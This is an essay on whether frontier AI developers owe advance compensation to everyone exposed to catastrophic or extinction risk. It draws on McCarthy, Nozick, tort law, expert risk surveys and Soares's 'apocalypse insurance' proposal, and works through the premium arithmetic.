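# Paying People in Advance for Catastrophic AI Risk

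## What it means to pay people for a risk before any harm

Ex ante compensation is payment for bearing a risk, made before anyone knows whether harm will follow. Economists and philosophers contrast it with ex post compensation, which is payment for harm after it happens. Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that only ex ante compensation could work for human extinction, the worst outcome they fear from AI, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. In their view, the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, owe money now to everyone they put at risk. The argument depends on what risk imposition (exposing other people to a chance of harm they did not choose) does to those people, and on whether money can make up for it.

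### One plant and three ways to compensate

Suppose a chemical plant has 10,000 neighbours, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from a gas leak. A leak kills only those who happen to be downwind. On average one neighbour will die, and nobody knows which. Suppose also, just to keep the arithmetic easy, that $5 million is the right sum for a death.

Under ex post compensation, the owner pays only if a neighbour dies, in which case her family receives $5 million and the other 9,999 households receive nothing. Under ex ante compensation, the owner pays every neighbour $500 at the start, which is $5 million multiplied by 1 in 10,000, and owes nothing more whatever happens. The owner expects to spend $5 million either way, but ex ante compensation spreads the money over the whole neighbourhood, so a bereaved family receives the same $500 as everyone else.

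A third possibility is that the owner pays nobody. Suppose the plant brings its owner and customers, say, $20 million in benefits, so they could pay all the neighbours and still be better off. The plant then passes what economists call the Kaldor-Hicks test, after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. It passes even though the neighbours receive nothing. Anyone who defends AI development on the ground that its total benefits exceed its total expected harms is relying on the same test.

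Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, compares the first two schemes using a case about air travel. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one in a million chance of severe injury from falling debris. The airlines can either pay $500,000 to each person injured, or pay 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to the injured. The $500,000 is assumed to be full compensation, which Endörfer, following Robert Nozick, defines as leaving a person no worse off than he would have been without the act. Endörfer finds the 50-cent scheme callous. A farmer who loses an arm to falling debris is treated badly if he gets only 50 cents, especially when the airline could easily have provided the larger sum. That seems right, and it means that payment after the harm is usually better in ordinary cases, so anyone who favors payment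 beforehand has to explain why the ordinary arrangement fails.

Insurance is easy to confuse with ex ante compensation because somebody does pay in advance. The National Academies describe buying insurance as an ex ante step for dealing with ex post consequences, with a premium paid now and claims paid later. If the plant's owner buys a policy, the premium goes to an insurer, and the neighbours receive money only after an accident. That is ex post compensation with the funding arranged early. Ex ante compensation goes to the exposed people themselves before any harm occurs. The confusion matters because one version of the AI proposal is called "apocalypse insurance". In the online discussion of *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a commenter objected that something which pays out in advance is not insurance, which is a fair point about the word.

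### Why AI raises the question

If the plant instead had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single explosion that killed all 10,000 neighbours at once, each neighbour's risk would be the same as before, and so would the $500. But the bill after the explosion would come to $50 billion. The owner would go bankrupt long before paying it all, and the heirs would hold claims against a company with no assets. Lawyers call such an owner judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the damage it may cause.

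If the explosion killed everyone on Earth, no heirs or courts would remain. As Levine (2025) notes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, there would be no one left to sue, so nobody would pay. Governments usually pay when firms cannot cover a disaster, but they could not do so here. Trout (2024), who proposes that governments indemnify AI developers in return for a fee on each training run, concedes that governments are judgment-proof against existential risks.

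An October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, notes that liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It concludes that the only option left is regulation before any harm occurs, through licences, independent testing and legal power to halt. The piece overlooks payment before the harm, which a government could require alongside regulation.

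The argument that people must be paid in advance because nobody would be left to compensate afterwards applies only to extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes any harm on a very large scale. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed two million people would be a catastrophe, but it would leave relatives, courts and perhaps a solvent developer, so compensation afterwards would be difficult but conceivable.

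### Hazard pay, nuclear pools and risk premiums

Hazard pay is the closest familiar practice to paying people for a risk in advance. A worker who does dangerous work is paid extra, and she keeps the money whether or not an accident happens. Economists use these wage differences to estimate how much people charge for small risks of death. If the job kills her, her employer could still compensate her family, which would be impossible after an extinction. She also has a contract and can quit, whereas people exposed to AI risk signed nothing and could not avoid extinction by moving. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, a Cato Institute article, makes a similar point about people who already lived beside a hazard when it appeared. It argues that saying they "accepted" the risk presumes a deliberate choice they never made. The article treats newcomers who knowingly move near a hazard as a harder case,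 but the only newcomers to AI risk are newborns, who have even less choice.

Nuclear power offers a different model. United States law binds reactor operators into a liability pool, a fund or mutual obligation through which an industry pays for accidents too large for one firm. The neighbours of a reactor have no contract with it, which makes them more like the people exposed to AI than the worker is. But after a reactor accident, other companies survive and can pay, and the neighbours may survive to claim. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, imagines a society that has agreed that nuclear power is worth its dangers, where some people live right next to a plant and others very far away. Compensating the people nearby then evens out an uneven burden. Extinction would reach everyone wherever they live, so there is no less exposed group to compensate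 a more exposed one, and the money has to come from whoever creates the risk or gains from it.

A risk premium is the extra money a person receives for accepting a risk. Lenders, for example, charge a shaky company more interest than a sound one. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* applies the idea to AI through catastrophe bonds, securities whose buyers earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that reflects its safety practices, so safer companies would pay less. The scheme is appealing because the price moves with the danger. But investors choose to buy the bond, can sell it again, and stake money rather than their lives. The premium also goes to them, while the public bears the physical risk and receives no payment.

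### How likely people think it is

Any payment for risk needs a probability, and the published ones disagree widely, partly because they answer different questions.

The largest recent exercise is a Delphi study, a survey in rounds where experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them finished all three. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity for the following five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democratic norms. If governments and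 companies take no new precautions, the panel gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities of AI systems came highest at 21.5 percent (95 percent interval 16.9 to 26.4), just ahead of weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent. With the survey's "pragmatic mitigations", both fell to 12 percent, five risks remained above 10 percent, and none fell below 5 percent.

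These probabilities cover catastrophes well short of extinction, including a $100 billion loss in which nobody died. Adding the 24 figures together would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and the survey did not ask for that chance. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) do. They note that forecasting tournaments that set the bar nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

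In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant scenarios that could destabilise society or involve severe misuse of AI as well as existential threats, so his figure also covers more than extinction. A year later he was more wary of single numbers. In a CNN interview quoted in DNA India's *Can AI threaten human survival?*, he said a flat 10 percent sounds like a roll of the dice, and that the chance is very low if the industry takes the right path and could be higher than that if it takes the wrong one. That same month, another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, as McGreevy (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

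Amodei's objection matters for payment because, if the danger depends on how developers behave, no single price suits them all. A charge based on the average risk would be too high for a careful company and too low for a reckless one.

People still cite two older sets of estimates in these arguments, though both predate the systems now in use and are more useful as history than as current estimates. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023, and the median answer was a 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, or 10 percent under another wording of the question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest reported the same year, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3 percent among domain experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

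Because extinction would kill everyone, even the lowest estimate, 0.38 percent, gives each person 38 chances in 10,000 of dying, which is 38 times the risk the plant's neighbour faces. A 10 percent estimate gives a thousand times the neighbour's risk. The Delphi figures are for disasters that kill at least 1 million people. A disaster that killed 1 million out of about 8 billion would kill 1 person in 8,000, so a 21.5 percent chance of it gives the average person odds of roughly 1 in 37,000, which is safer than living beside the plant. A real catastrophe might kill far more than the minimum, and the 0.38 percent is spread over decades that many people alive now would not live to see. Still, the highest reported probability need not imply the largest payment.

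### A payment for risk and a share in the gains

Paying people for a risk is different from giving them a share of the wealth AI creates, through a public fund or a dividend, though the two are often confused. If a company trains a model with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, earns nothing from it and closes, it has no gains to share. But if payment for risk is due at all, the company owed it from the day the exposure began. If another company builds a perfectly safe system and makes a fortune, nobody has a claim for bearing risk. People may well have other grounds for a share, for example that their writing trained the model, that their taxes paid for the research, or that extreme inequality is bad in itself.

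Confusing the two lets a promise pass for a payment. In the discussion under *Apocalypse insurance*, a commenter imagines OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announcing that it will keep 10 percent of the universe after creating superintelligence and leave humanity the rest. When billed for the risk, the company changes the split to 9 and 91. On paper, the extra 1 percent is worth far more than any premium, but the company has paid nothing and the danger is unchanged. People would also receive a share of future gains only if things went well, and only after the risk was over. The share might still be a good bargain for the people exposed, but it is not ex ante compensation unless they can hold it, sell it or spend it beforehand.

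Whether anyone owes such a payment is a moral question, since a person who lives her whole life unharmed beside the plant may have lost nothing. If she has lost something, it is still unclear how much she is owed, and whether any amount is enough when everyone's life is at risk at once. It is also unclear who should pay. The Delphi panel rated developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies (governments, regulators and standards bodies) as most responsible for addressing the risks, and users and the affected public as most vulnerable to them. These ratings suggest that the first group should pay the second, but not how much each payer should contribute. The people to be paid are also hard to list: presumably everyone alive, including those who have never heard of the companies, and possibly people not yet born, who cannot receive money yet.

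## Is being put at risk a loss that must be paid for?

A woman who lives beside a chemical plant for forty years and dies at ninety of an unrelated cause seems to have lost nothing because of the plant. If so, its owner owes her nothing, and a developer whose AI model never hurts anyone owes nothing either. The philosopher David McCarthy disagrees. He holds that the owner did owe her for the risk, but may well have compensated her without giving her any money.

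### McCarthy's argument

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, holds that each of us has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us, a claim he calls the Risk Thesis. The obvious objection is that everybody imposes risks all the time. Driving past a pedestrian gives her a tiny chance of dying, so if rights were absolute, nobody would be allowed to drive.

His next premise is that rights are not absolute, an idea he takes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose a man will die unless he takes a little of his neighbor's drug, and she is away on holiday and has plenty. He may take it, but he must compensate her afterwards. That duty makes sense only if he infringed her right, so some infringements are permissible. Roughly, an infringement is permissible when the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder.

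McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A one in ten chance of a ten-unit harm burdens someone as much as a certain harm of one unit. An ordinary drive needs very little good to justify it, while speeding needs a reason like having a critically injured passenger. No ordinary benefit justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent. McCarthy thinks people should ask for consent before imposing a risk, unless asking would be too burdensome, as it often is when a small risk falls on many people.

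The last premise is that anyone who infringes a right, permissibly or not, owes compensation to the right's holder. Together the premises imply that people may impose many risks without consent, but must compensate the people they expose for the risk itself. McCarthy had reached the same conclusion in his dissertation, *Morality and Risk* (1995).

Requiring compensation for being put at risk sounds absurd, because almost nobody pays for risks that come to nothing. McCarthy replies that a risk worsens a person's prospects, so anything that restores her prospects compensates her. Suppose she faces a one in ten chance of losing $100. Under what McCarthy calls the Direct Payment Rule, she receives $10 now. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, she receives only a guarantee that the person who imposed the risk will cover the loss if it happens. The guarantee compensates her fully even if it never pays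 out, because she ends up no worse off whether or not the loss happens. The woman beside the plant had such a guarantee, provided that the plant's owner was liable and could pay.

McCarthy prefers the guarantee in most cases for practical reasons. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, direct payment would in the long run make people pay ten thousand times as often as a guarantee would. It would also require someone to work out who exposed whom, and to how large a risk. A guarantee covers the harm whatever its probability, which McCarthy calls a "truly delightful feature".

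The premise most open to attack is that people have a right not to be put at risk. McCarthy defends it mainly by pointing to how much it explains, including why consent matters and why people may use force to stop some risky acts. He also assumes that whether an act is permissible depends on its expected rather than actual consequences, though he grants that there is a lot to be said for the opposing view. Someone who holds that view can reply that imposing a risk infringes no right if no harm results.

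One compromise, which Thomson raised and dropped, limits the right to high risks. McCarthy tests it with the case of Smith, who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical. Smith can dump it in a pond, which gives his neighbor a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or pour it into a river, which gives a million people a 1 in a million chance each. If only the larger individual risk counts as high, only dumping in the pond infringes a right, even though the river would kill one person on average, 100,000 times the pond's expected toll. I think this is a good reason not to excuse a risk on the grounds that each person's share is small, though McCarthy admits that nobody has a clear theory of how rights add up across people. The compromise would not help AI developers much anyway, since even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent is 380 times the risk to Smith's neighbor.

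### Nozick on fear and the gains from exchange

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick calls an act that infringes someone's rights without their consent a boundary crossing. He asks why a society should forbid any such act if the victim is fully compensated.

One of Nozick's answers is that full compensation gives all the profit to the people who impose the risk. It leaves the victim as well off as before, so she gets only the lowest price she would have accepted. If the plant's neighbors would each accept $500, any price between that and $2,000 a head would leave both sides better off, since the plant is worth $20 million to its owner and customers. Under full compensation the price is always $500, and the people who imposed the risk keep the whole $15 million surplus. Nozick has no theory of the fair price, but he sees no reason why one side should take everything.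 He contrasts full compensation with "market compensation", the price the parties would have reached by negotiating first, and thinks the best way to find that price is to let them negotiate.

If Nozick is right, a fair price would be higher than the expected harm. The bargained price would rise with the activity's value to the developer, but it would still be a price for bearing the risk, unlike a dividend from AI's profits. McCarthy thinks he can answer this worry by raising the guarantee above the value of the harm.

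Nozick's other answer is that the risk itself causes fear. A man who hears that somebody broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think that fair. But if a stranger told him, "I might break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he would spend the month in dread, and he would get nothing for it if the stranger never came. Knowing that such attacks are allowed would also make the whole population anxious, and no single attacker could fairly pay for that. Nozick concludes that a society may prohibit such acts even when the attackers would pay their victims in full.

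Fear is a weaker basis for paying everyone for AI risk, because many people have never thought about the risk and don't fear it. But people who are frightened have already suffered a loss, the fear itself, and their claim for it does not depend on any theory about risk. McCarthy suggests either treating fear as a separate harm or enlarging the guarantee to cover it.

Nozick also notes that a rule allowing an injury only if it is compensated in effect forbids any injury that nobody can compensate for. For extinction, this points towards a ban rather than payment. But he found risks harder to handle than injuries that are certain, and he thought that a ban could itself create a duty to compensate. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes his main example, a dominant protection agency that stops other people from enforcing their own rights because of the danger and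 fear this would cause. The agency may do so, but it must compensate the people it stops. A developer under a ban might try to claim the same compensation. However, Nozick reserves it for people whom a ban seriously disadvantages by closing off an ordinary activity such as driving, and training a frontier model is hardly an ordinary activity.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

McCarthy's conclusion would be easier to reach if exposure to risk were already a harm, because nearly everyone accepts that people who wrongfully harm others owe them something. Two cases help to test whether it is. In the first, a woman aims a revolver with one live round in its six chambers at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and he never learns what she did. The second case is the same except that the round is a blank, which she has no reason to suspect, so he is never in danger.

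Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that risk can be a harm. She holds that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, and that someone who imposes one damages that interest even if nothing further happens. She means objective risk, which depends on how often acts of that type cause harm, regardless of what anyone believes. On her view, the shooter harms the sleeper if the round is live but not if it is a blank.

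The legal philosopher Stephen Perry argued against counting risk as a harm. Handfield and Pisciotta's *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* sets out his argument before defending McCarthy. Perry agrees that a risk which turns out to have been zero harmed nobody, whatever the evidence suggested at the time, so if risk is ever a harm, it must be objective risk. But an objective frequency depends on which group of acts one counts. In Russian roulette, one in six of all trigger pulls kills, but none of the pulls with the cylinder in exactly this position do. If the world is deterministic, a fine enough description always brings the probability to zero or one, and the sleeper with the live round was in no more danger than the sleeper with the blank. In practice people choose the narrowest group for which they have figures, so whether the sleeper with the live round was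 harmed would depend on how much they happened to know, which Perry finds an odd thing to say about a harm.

His objection is harder to answer for AI than for roulette, where we can count the outcomes of many similar acts. We have no record of how often superhuman AI systems end humanity, so on a frequency account there may be no objective risk for Finkelstein's theory to apply to.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that putting people at risk harms them by reducing their freedom to choose among safe options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. Oberdiek judges risk by the evidence available to a reasonable person, so he seems committed to saying that the shooter harms the sleeper even when the gun holds a blank. Rowe disagrees in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* He argues that a trap makes a path dangerous,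 but the shooter's belief exists only in her mind and cannot set back anything in the sleeper's life. Oberdiek could fairly reply that the evidence available to a reasonable person is more than one shooter's opinion. He would still have to explain how such evidence could make the shot harmful to a man who was asleep and in no danger.

Rowe challenges Finkelstein with a thought experiment he calls Deadly Bingo. A machine tumbles twenty numbered balls and fires a gun at an unsuspecting man if number 13 comes out. The machine poses no risk before anyone switches it on, and the outcome is settled once a ball comes out, so any risk exists only while the balls tumble. Suppose a perfect predictor knows that number 13 will not come out. A guardian of the man's interests who also knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk did the man no harm. A guardian without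 the prediction would certainly pay, but Rowe replies that this appeals to our ignorance and so relies on subjective risk.

Rowe says he rejects only the claim that risk is harm. He thinks the shooter clearly wrongs the sleeper, whether the round is live or blank. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends a version of the harm view, on which exposure to risk can harm people who do not want it, though he acknowledges that he is arguing against the dominant view.

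Rowe and Perry seem to have the stronger argument about harm, but McCarthy's theory requires only that imposing the risk infringes a right. He judges risk by the beliefs that are reasonable for the person imposing it, so the shooter infringes the sleeper's right in both cases. At $5 million for a death, a direct payment would come to about $833,000 each time, and the shooter would not get a refund when the blank was discovered. For AI, proof in 2050 that today's models could never have killed everyone would not cancel a debt for risks that were reasonable to fear in 2026. A developer's sincere belief that its model was safe would not cancel the debt either. Handfield and Pisciotta stress that the relevant probability is the one a person should reasonably have calculated.

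### What courts do about exposure without injury

Tort law, which covers private claims for wrongful injury, is mostly consistent with Perry's view. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2023; a different Perry) cite several scholars who treat harm as a general requirement of tort, including Finkelstein, who writes that "there can be no damages if no one has been harmed". Peisch and Matloff (2020), in *The Uninjured Plaintiff*, warn fellow defense lawyers to prepare for claims that fall outside that tradition. In *Risk, Death and Harm*, Adler (2003) argues that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk, in the frequency sense, should be neither a tort nor a crime.

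Awards for medical monitoring compensate people for an expense, not for the risk that makes it necessary. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), New Jersey's supreme court allowed residents who had drunk water contaminated by a landfill to recover the cost of regular medical checks, but refused damages for their increased risk of disease. Vincent, in *Compensation for Mere Exposure to Risk*, points out that monitoring costs, like anxiety about future illness, are actual losses. A person who pays for yearly scans loses that money whether or not she falls ill. Exposure to extinction risk creates no such expense, because there is no disease to monitor for.

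Claims for a lost chance come closer to treating risk itself as a loss. In the English case *Hotson v. East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital failed to diagnose a boy's hip injury promptly. The trial judge found that the delay had deprived him of a one in four chance of a good recovery and awarded him a quarter of full damages, but the House of Lords overturned the award. Some American courts do allow such claims. The law professor Glen Robinson, whose argument Vincent examines, thinks these claims support payment for exposure to risk too. He reasons that if courts compensate people for losing a chance of something good, they should also compensate people for gaining a chance of something bad. He would let people exposed to toxic substances sue while they are still at risk, for damages equal to the value of the risk.

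Vincent answers with the example of a prisoner in a room with four doors. One leads to safety and the others to hungry lions, but the prisoner does not know which is which. Three doors are open, including the safe one. Locking the safe door makes escape impossible, whereas unlocking the remaining lion's door only makes a bad choice more likely. Vincent compares patients in lost-chance cases to the prisoner whose safe door is locked, because by the time of the trial they know they will never recover. People merely exposed to a risk may still escape harm. This weakens Robinson's claim that existing law already supports him. It does not show that the law is right, and Vincent expressly declines to address that question.

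Handfield and Pisciotta do not think the law's insistence on injury is strong evidence against McCarthy, because the Natural Lottery Rule requires the same payments as negligence law: nothing unless harm follows, and then the full loss. They use this to answer the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who objected that a theory of liability for risk cannot explain why courts measure damages by the victim's actual loss. Guaranteeing full compensation for actual loss is one way to pay for a risk, so courts that measure damages this way may already be carrying out McCarthy's theory.

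Ripstein also asked how such a theory could explain why only careless people are liable. Handfield and Pisciotta reply that a defender can define "imposing a risk" as lawyers define breach of a duty of care, so that nobody who behaves carefully imposes any risk. They admit that this is something of a legal fiction. It would also work badly for AI, because a developer that followed every accepted safety practice would owe nothing, even if its model still had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The Risk Thesis as McCarthy states it would cover that developer, but it departs further from what courts do. Handfield and Pisciotta concede that Ripstein probably describes existing law better, and claim only that McCarthy's theory fits the law well enough to serve as a standard for reforming it.

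Handfield and Pisciotta take their best case for reform from McCarthy's *Liability and risk* (1996). Scientists accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. If a court waits to see whether she falls ill, and she does, no award is likely to make up for her approaching death. Yet she might have accepted so small a risk beforehand in return for money. It is therefore easier to compensate her for the risk than for the harm, and Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying her at once.

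### Paying for the risk and again for the harm

If people have a right against risk and a right against harm, then someone who is injured could apparently claim twice. McCarthy avoids this by denying that there are two rights. In his view, knowingly harming a person is just imposing a risk of harm on her with a probability of one, so the right against risk already covers it and she has one claim. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, criticizes rights-based theories of tort in general but similarly treats imposing a risk and imposing a harm as the same conduct seen at different times.

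The plant owner's advance payments already cover the whole expected harm of $5 million. If he must also pay $5 million to the family of anyone who dies, his expected bill doubles to $10 million. So a neighbor who has received $500 as full payment for the risk should have no further claim. But the same arrangement seemed callous in Endörfer's case of the farmer who loses an arm to falling debris.

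The owner could instead pay everyone $250 now and promise $2.5 million to a bereaved family. His expected cost is still $5 million, and the family receives a substantial sum. Any other split also works if the two shares add up to the full amount.

With AI, compensation can be divided by type of harm, so that an advance payment covers only extinction and ordinary liability covers disasters that leave survivors. The family of someone who died in an AI-assisted pandemic could then sue for the full loss even if they had accepted the advance payment, because that payment was for a different risk. If the advance payment covered every catastrophic risk, a court would have to deduct it from the family's award or let them collect twice.

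### When nobody could pay afterwards

McCarthy claims that a guarantee is as good as cash, provided the person who imposes the risk is certain to honor it. The single explosion that would kill all the plant's neighbors doesn't meet that condition. An owner with $50 million could pay only a tenth of a cent on each dollar of the $50 billion bill, so the guarantee supposedly worth $500 to each neighbor is worth 50 cents. If the explosion would kill everyone on Earth, the guarantee is worth nothing.

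Handfield and Pisciotta consider two further rules. One makes each contributor pay a share of an injured person's loss in proportion to the risk it created. The other makes everyone who imposes risks pay an amount equal to the expected harm into a common pool for the injured. Both compensate people only after they are hurt, so neither could pay anyone after an extinction, which leaves only direct payment. McCarthy does not discuss extinction, but he says the right rule for each kind of risk is roughly the one that people can most easily comply with and enforce. By that test, his theory favors paying for this risk in advance. Nate Soares's proposal that AI developers pay everyone now also depends on this step.

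The practical objections to direct payment also change when the risk falls on everyone. Nobody has to work out who was exposed, so the main difficulty becomes estimating the probability of catastrophe without past cases to check the estimate against.

People who think that compensation requires harm must conclude that a developer can never owe anything for imposing a risk of extinction, however large the risk. If humanity survives, the harm did not happen, and if it does not, nobody is left to claim. They can accept this and say that such risks should be forbidden instead. Fried would add that whether the state should allow an activity is a separate question from who should bear its costs. McCarthy's theory separates them too, since a risk that does too little good stays impermissible even if the person who imposed it pays. Someone can consistently want AI developers to stop and also want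 them to pay for as long as they continue.

It is harder to say how much they would owe. Handfield and Pisciotta would give Jones whatever sum would have persuaded her to accept the radiation beforehand, which assumes that she had a right to refuse it.

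## The proposal that AI developers pay everyone in advance

McCarthy bases advance payment on a right not to be put at risk, while Nate Soares bases it on the simpler idea that people should pay for the damage they do. Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, made this argument in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong under the username So8res. He was answering the charge that libertarians who want to stop AI development are inconsistent, since they want the state to leave markets alone except when they are afraid of the results.

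### From lead dust to extinction

Soares starts with a neighbor whose factory gives off lead dust that threatens a child's health. A libertarian can respond by insisting that the owner pay for the damage, without banning the factory. If the bill is high enough, the owner will switch to another metal or find a way to contain the dust.

Liability insurance exists for cases where a person can do more damage than he can pay for. Soares imagines a hundred people who each have a 1 percent chance of causing damage ten times greater than their means. If each owns $1 million, an accident costs $10 million, and contributions of $100,000 each cover the one accident the group can expect. Someone who takes the same risk with neither the money nor the insurance keeps the gains if things go well and leaves other people with the losses if they don't, which Soares calls "theft with extra steps".

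The argument depends mostly on this step, which has an odd consequence. Whether a risk counts as theft depends on the wealth of whoever takes it, so a careless billionaire may not be a thief while a careful driver without insurance is one. McCarthy would say that both owe something for the risk, and that the billionaire's wealth only means he can honor his guarantee. This doesn't help AI developers, though, because no company could pay for the deaths of everyone.

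When Soares made this argument in person, people kept objecting that insurance pays nothing until the disaster happens. If Alice must buy a policy against destroying the world, an insurer will sell her one for almost nothing, since it will never have to pay a claim. A real insurer might well refuse. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) uses tests that date back to Berliner in 1982, including whether losses occur at random, whether the largest possible loss has a limit, and whether anyone can assess the risk. AI extinction fails at least the second test. Whether the insurer refuses or sells cheaply, the people at risk receive nothing.

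Soares concludes that AI developers have to pay everyone now. He describes the payment as a trade. If a company expects to make a great deal by taking a small chance with your life, it can offer you enough that you would rather have both the money and the risk than neither, and still have plenty left over. Airplanes might crash into the houses they fly over, and a strict libertarian could bill the airlines a very small amount for that risk. Under this proposal, a developer that can't pay everyone enough has to stop.

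This would not be a trade in the usual sense, because a seller can normally say no. No company can bargain with eight billion people, some of whom would refuse any sum, so in practice an authority would set the price and everyone would have to accept it. That is closer to a government buying land for a railway whether or not the farmer wants to sell.

### What Soares leaves open

Soares says he isn't trying to work out a full scheme, and doubts that the world has the logistical capacity to run one. He thinks developers should be able to pay partly out of the value their technology captures. At most, that value is what he calls the cosmic endowment, everything in the universe that a civilization starting from Earth could one day use. But he doubts that the endowment is theirs to give, and suggests that they might borrow against their own share of it. The size of that share is also unclear.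 If a safer group would have built the same technology a little later, the first company has added only the difference, and perhaps should borrow only against that.

He also leaves open how to assess the risk, and whether people who will never exist if humanity dies out have a claim. The second question greatly affects the price. Soares would set the premium at the risk of destroying the world multiplied by the size of the cosmic endowment, and no company could pay that in cash if the risk were high enough to worry about. Unless developers may pay out of the endowment, his premium would in effect ban them from taking the risk.

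Soares wants a ban anyway. In the same post he favors a coordinated global shutdown of AI, enforced by states, until people understand what they are doing. He would prefer that nobody traded with an uninsured developer, so that no state had to force anyone. He doesn't expect government action to succeed either, and says he turned to it after years of technical research that failed. He also discussed banning the race to superintelligence when he talked about his book with the podcaster Jim Rutt, according to the notes to Rutt's *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. He makes the insurance argument mainly to show people who dislike regulation that, by their own principles, what the developers are doing is already wrong.

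### The hundred-billion-dollar sum

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, worked out a price in the discussion under the post. He took the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, valued the world at twenty years of its economic output, and divided the result into 77 equal yearly instalments, from 2023 to 2100. His answer was about $100 billion a year. With world output at roughly $100 trillion, the steps are:

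- $100 trillion × 20 = $2,000 trillion, the value of the world
- $2,000 trillion × 0.0038 = $7.6 trillion, the expected loss
- $7.6 trillion ÷ 77 = about $99 billion a year

That comes to $950 in total for each of the world's 8 billion people, or about $12 a year. Alexander called his figure a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. A world worth $2,000 trillion works out to $250,000 a person. At the $5 million a death assumed for the chemical plant, a 0.38 percent risk would cost $19,000 a person.

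Alexander also worried that the method charges too much for tiny risks, since anyone with a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. He wondered whether that was fair or whether he had bad intuitions about how high 1 in 25 million is. The charge looks fair, or even cheap, because a 1 in 25 million chance of killing 8 billion people is 320 expected deaths, and the full bill of $80 million again comes to $250,000 per death.

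Each input moves the result in proportion, so twice the probability means twice the bill. The probability is also where the estimates differ most. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest of AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, which the group conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Alexander himself had once put AI extinction at 33 percent, as he recalls in *The Extinction Tournament*. The Anthropic researcher who put it above 10 percent within a decade was Evan Hubinger, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Keeping the world's value at $2,000 trillion gives these bills:

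| Probability and schedule | Total | Each year | Each person, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38%, 77 years (Alexander's sum) | $7.6 trillion | $99 billion | $12 |
| 3%, 77 years (domain experts in the same tournament) | $60 trillion | $780 billion | $97 |
| 10%, 77 years (survey median) | $200 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $325 |
| 18.3%, 77 years (survey mean) | $366 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $594 |
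| 33%, 77 years (Alexander's earlier estimate) | $660 trillion | $8.6 trillion | $1,071 |
| 10%, 10 years (Hubinger's lower bound) | $200 trillion | $20 trillion | $2,500 |

The two survey rows probably overstate the price of extinction alone, because the researchers' estimates also covered a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Whoever sets the charge must also choose between the median and the mean estimate. A charge meant to equal expected harm should use the mean, which makes it more than $2 trillion a year higher than the median would.

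The number of instalments matters as much as the probability, and Alexander's 77 can be read in two ways. Each payment could be the price of that year's share of the danger. Then no interest is due, but the payments should grow with the world economy, and at 3 percent growth the last would be more than nine times the first. Or the whole $7.6 trillion could be due at once, with the instalments repaying a loan to the developers. Valuing the world at twenty years of output is equivalent to discounting a constant income at 5 percent, and interest at that rate would raise the yearly payment to about $390 billion.

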